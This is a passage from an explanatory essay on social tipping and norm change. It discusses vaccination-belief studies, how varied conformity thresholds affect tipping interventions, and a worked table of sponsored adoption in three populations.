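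The same limit applies to studies that correct people's beliefs. McCombs School of Business' *Vaccination Gets a Boost When People Know Their Neighbors Are Doing it* describes a very large international survey about COVID-19. Respondents severely underestimated how many others in their communities would take the vaccine and became more willing to take it themselves when they learned the true share.

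Suppose people think vaccination coverage is 50% and then learn that it is 70%. Conformists with thresholds between those figures switch to getting vaccinated, and nonconformists with thresholds in that range switch to not getting vaccinated. The average effect on vaccination is the share of people in the first group minus the share in the second, so a positive effect means the first group is larger. It doesn't show how large either group is, or how anyone would respond to a figure of 90%.

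Announcing the true figure can still help distinguish a mistaken belief from a high threshold, as in the earlier example of two conformists who both switched at 77%. But some people may change their minds because they take the figure as evidence that the vaccine is safe. To test for this, an experimenter could first give everyone the same detailed safety information, then see whether the coverage figure still makes a difference.

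### Tipping policies when preferences vary

The simplest model of tipping assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Berger, Efferson and Vogt argue in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* that this assumption makes policymakers too optimistic about what a brief intervention can achieve, because people's preferences vary.

One example is the choice between an eight-hour train and a two-hour flight. Some people would take the train if many others did, because they dislike being better off than those who make the sacrifice. Others dislike being worse off than those who fly, or care mainly about their own time. A campaign might recruit the first group and then stall. Tipping is most promising when many people dislike having an unfair advantage and the new behaviour requires little sacrifice, as with switching off the lights in a public bathroom.

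The evidence they cite from real interventions fits this but, as they acknowledge, is only suggestive. Reviews find moderate effects at best, with smaller effects in more rigorous studies and for costly behaviours such as flying less. But researchers may have used different kinds of intervention for different behaviours. Most interventions also targeted individuals rather than trying to tip a whole group, so their modest effects are weak evidence against tipping. *Social norm change*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, adds that some norm-based interventions might backfire.

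Variety doesn't always make tipping harder, though. Here are three populations of conformists, all with an average threshold of 0.4. Nobody plays A at first, and a sponsor then pays a random 30% of people to play it for a while:

| Thresholds | Prevalence while the sponsor pays | Prevalence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.4 | 30% | 0% |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Two thirds at 0.15, one third at 0.9 | 77% | 67% |

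The push fails completely only in the population where everyone is alike. In the others, people with low thresholds join the paid group and raise prevalence further. In the second population everyone else then joins, but in the third the remaining people's thresholds are too high. Andreoni and colleagues likewise predict that change is somewhat more likely in societies whose members vary more in how much they expect to speed it up.

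Varied preferences thus make the outcome hard to predict from the average preference alone, as with Granovetter's crowds, so it is misleading to say that they make tipping less likely. A sponsor in this example could ask people what they would choose at each prevalence and learn in advance that the same budget would transform the second population but be wasted on the first.

Varied preferences can also make a change less permanent. The best-known tipping experiments can't show this, because Centola and colleagues paid everyone the same for either name, and everyone in Andreoni and colleagues' societies eventually preferred green. Lim and Neary's groups always included some people who preferred each strategy. Over 200 rounds, every group moved from one equilibrium's region to another's at least five times, and one did so 27 times. Real populations probably change more slowly than 20 students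 who choose every few seconds, but a policymaker who has tipped a divided population shouldn't assume the change will last.
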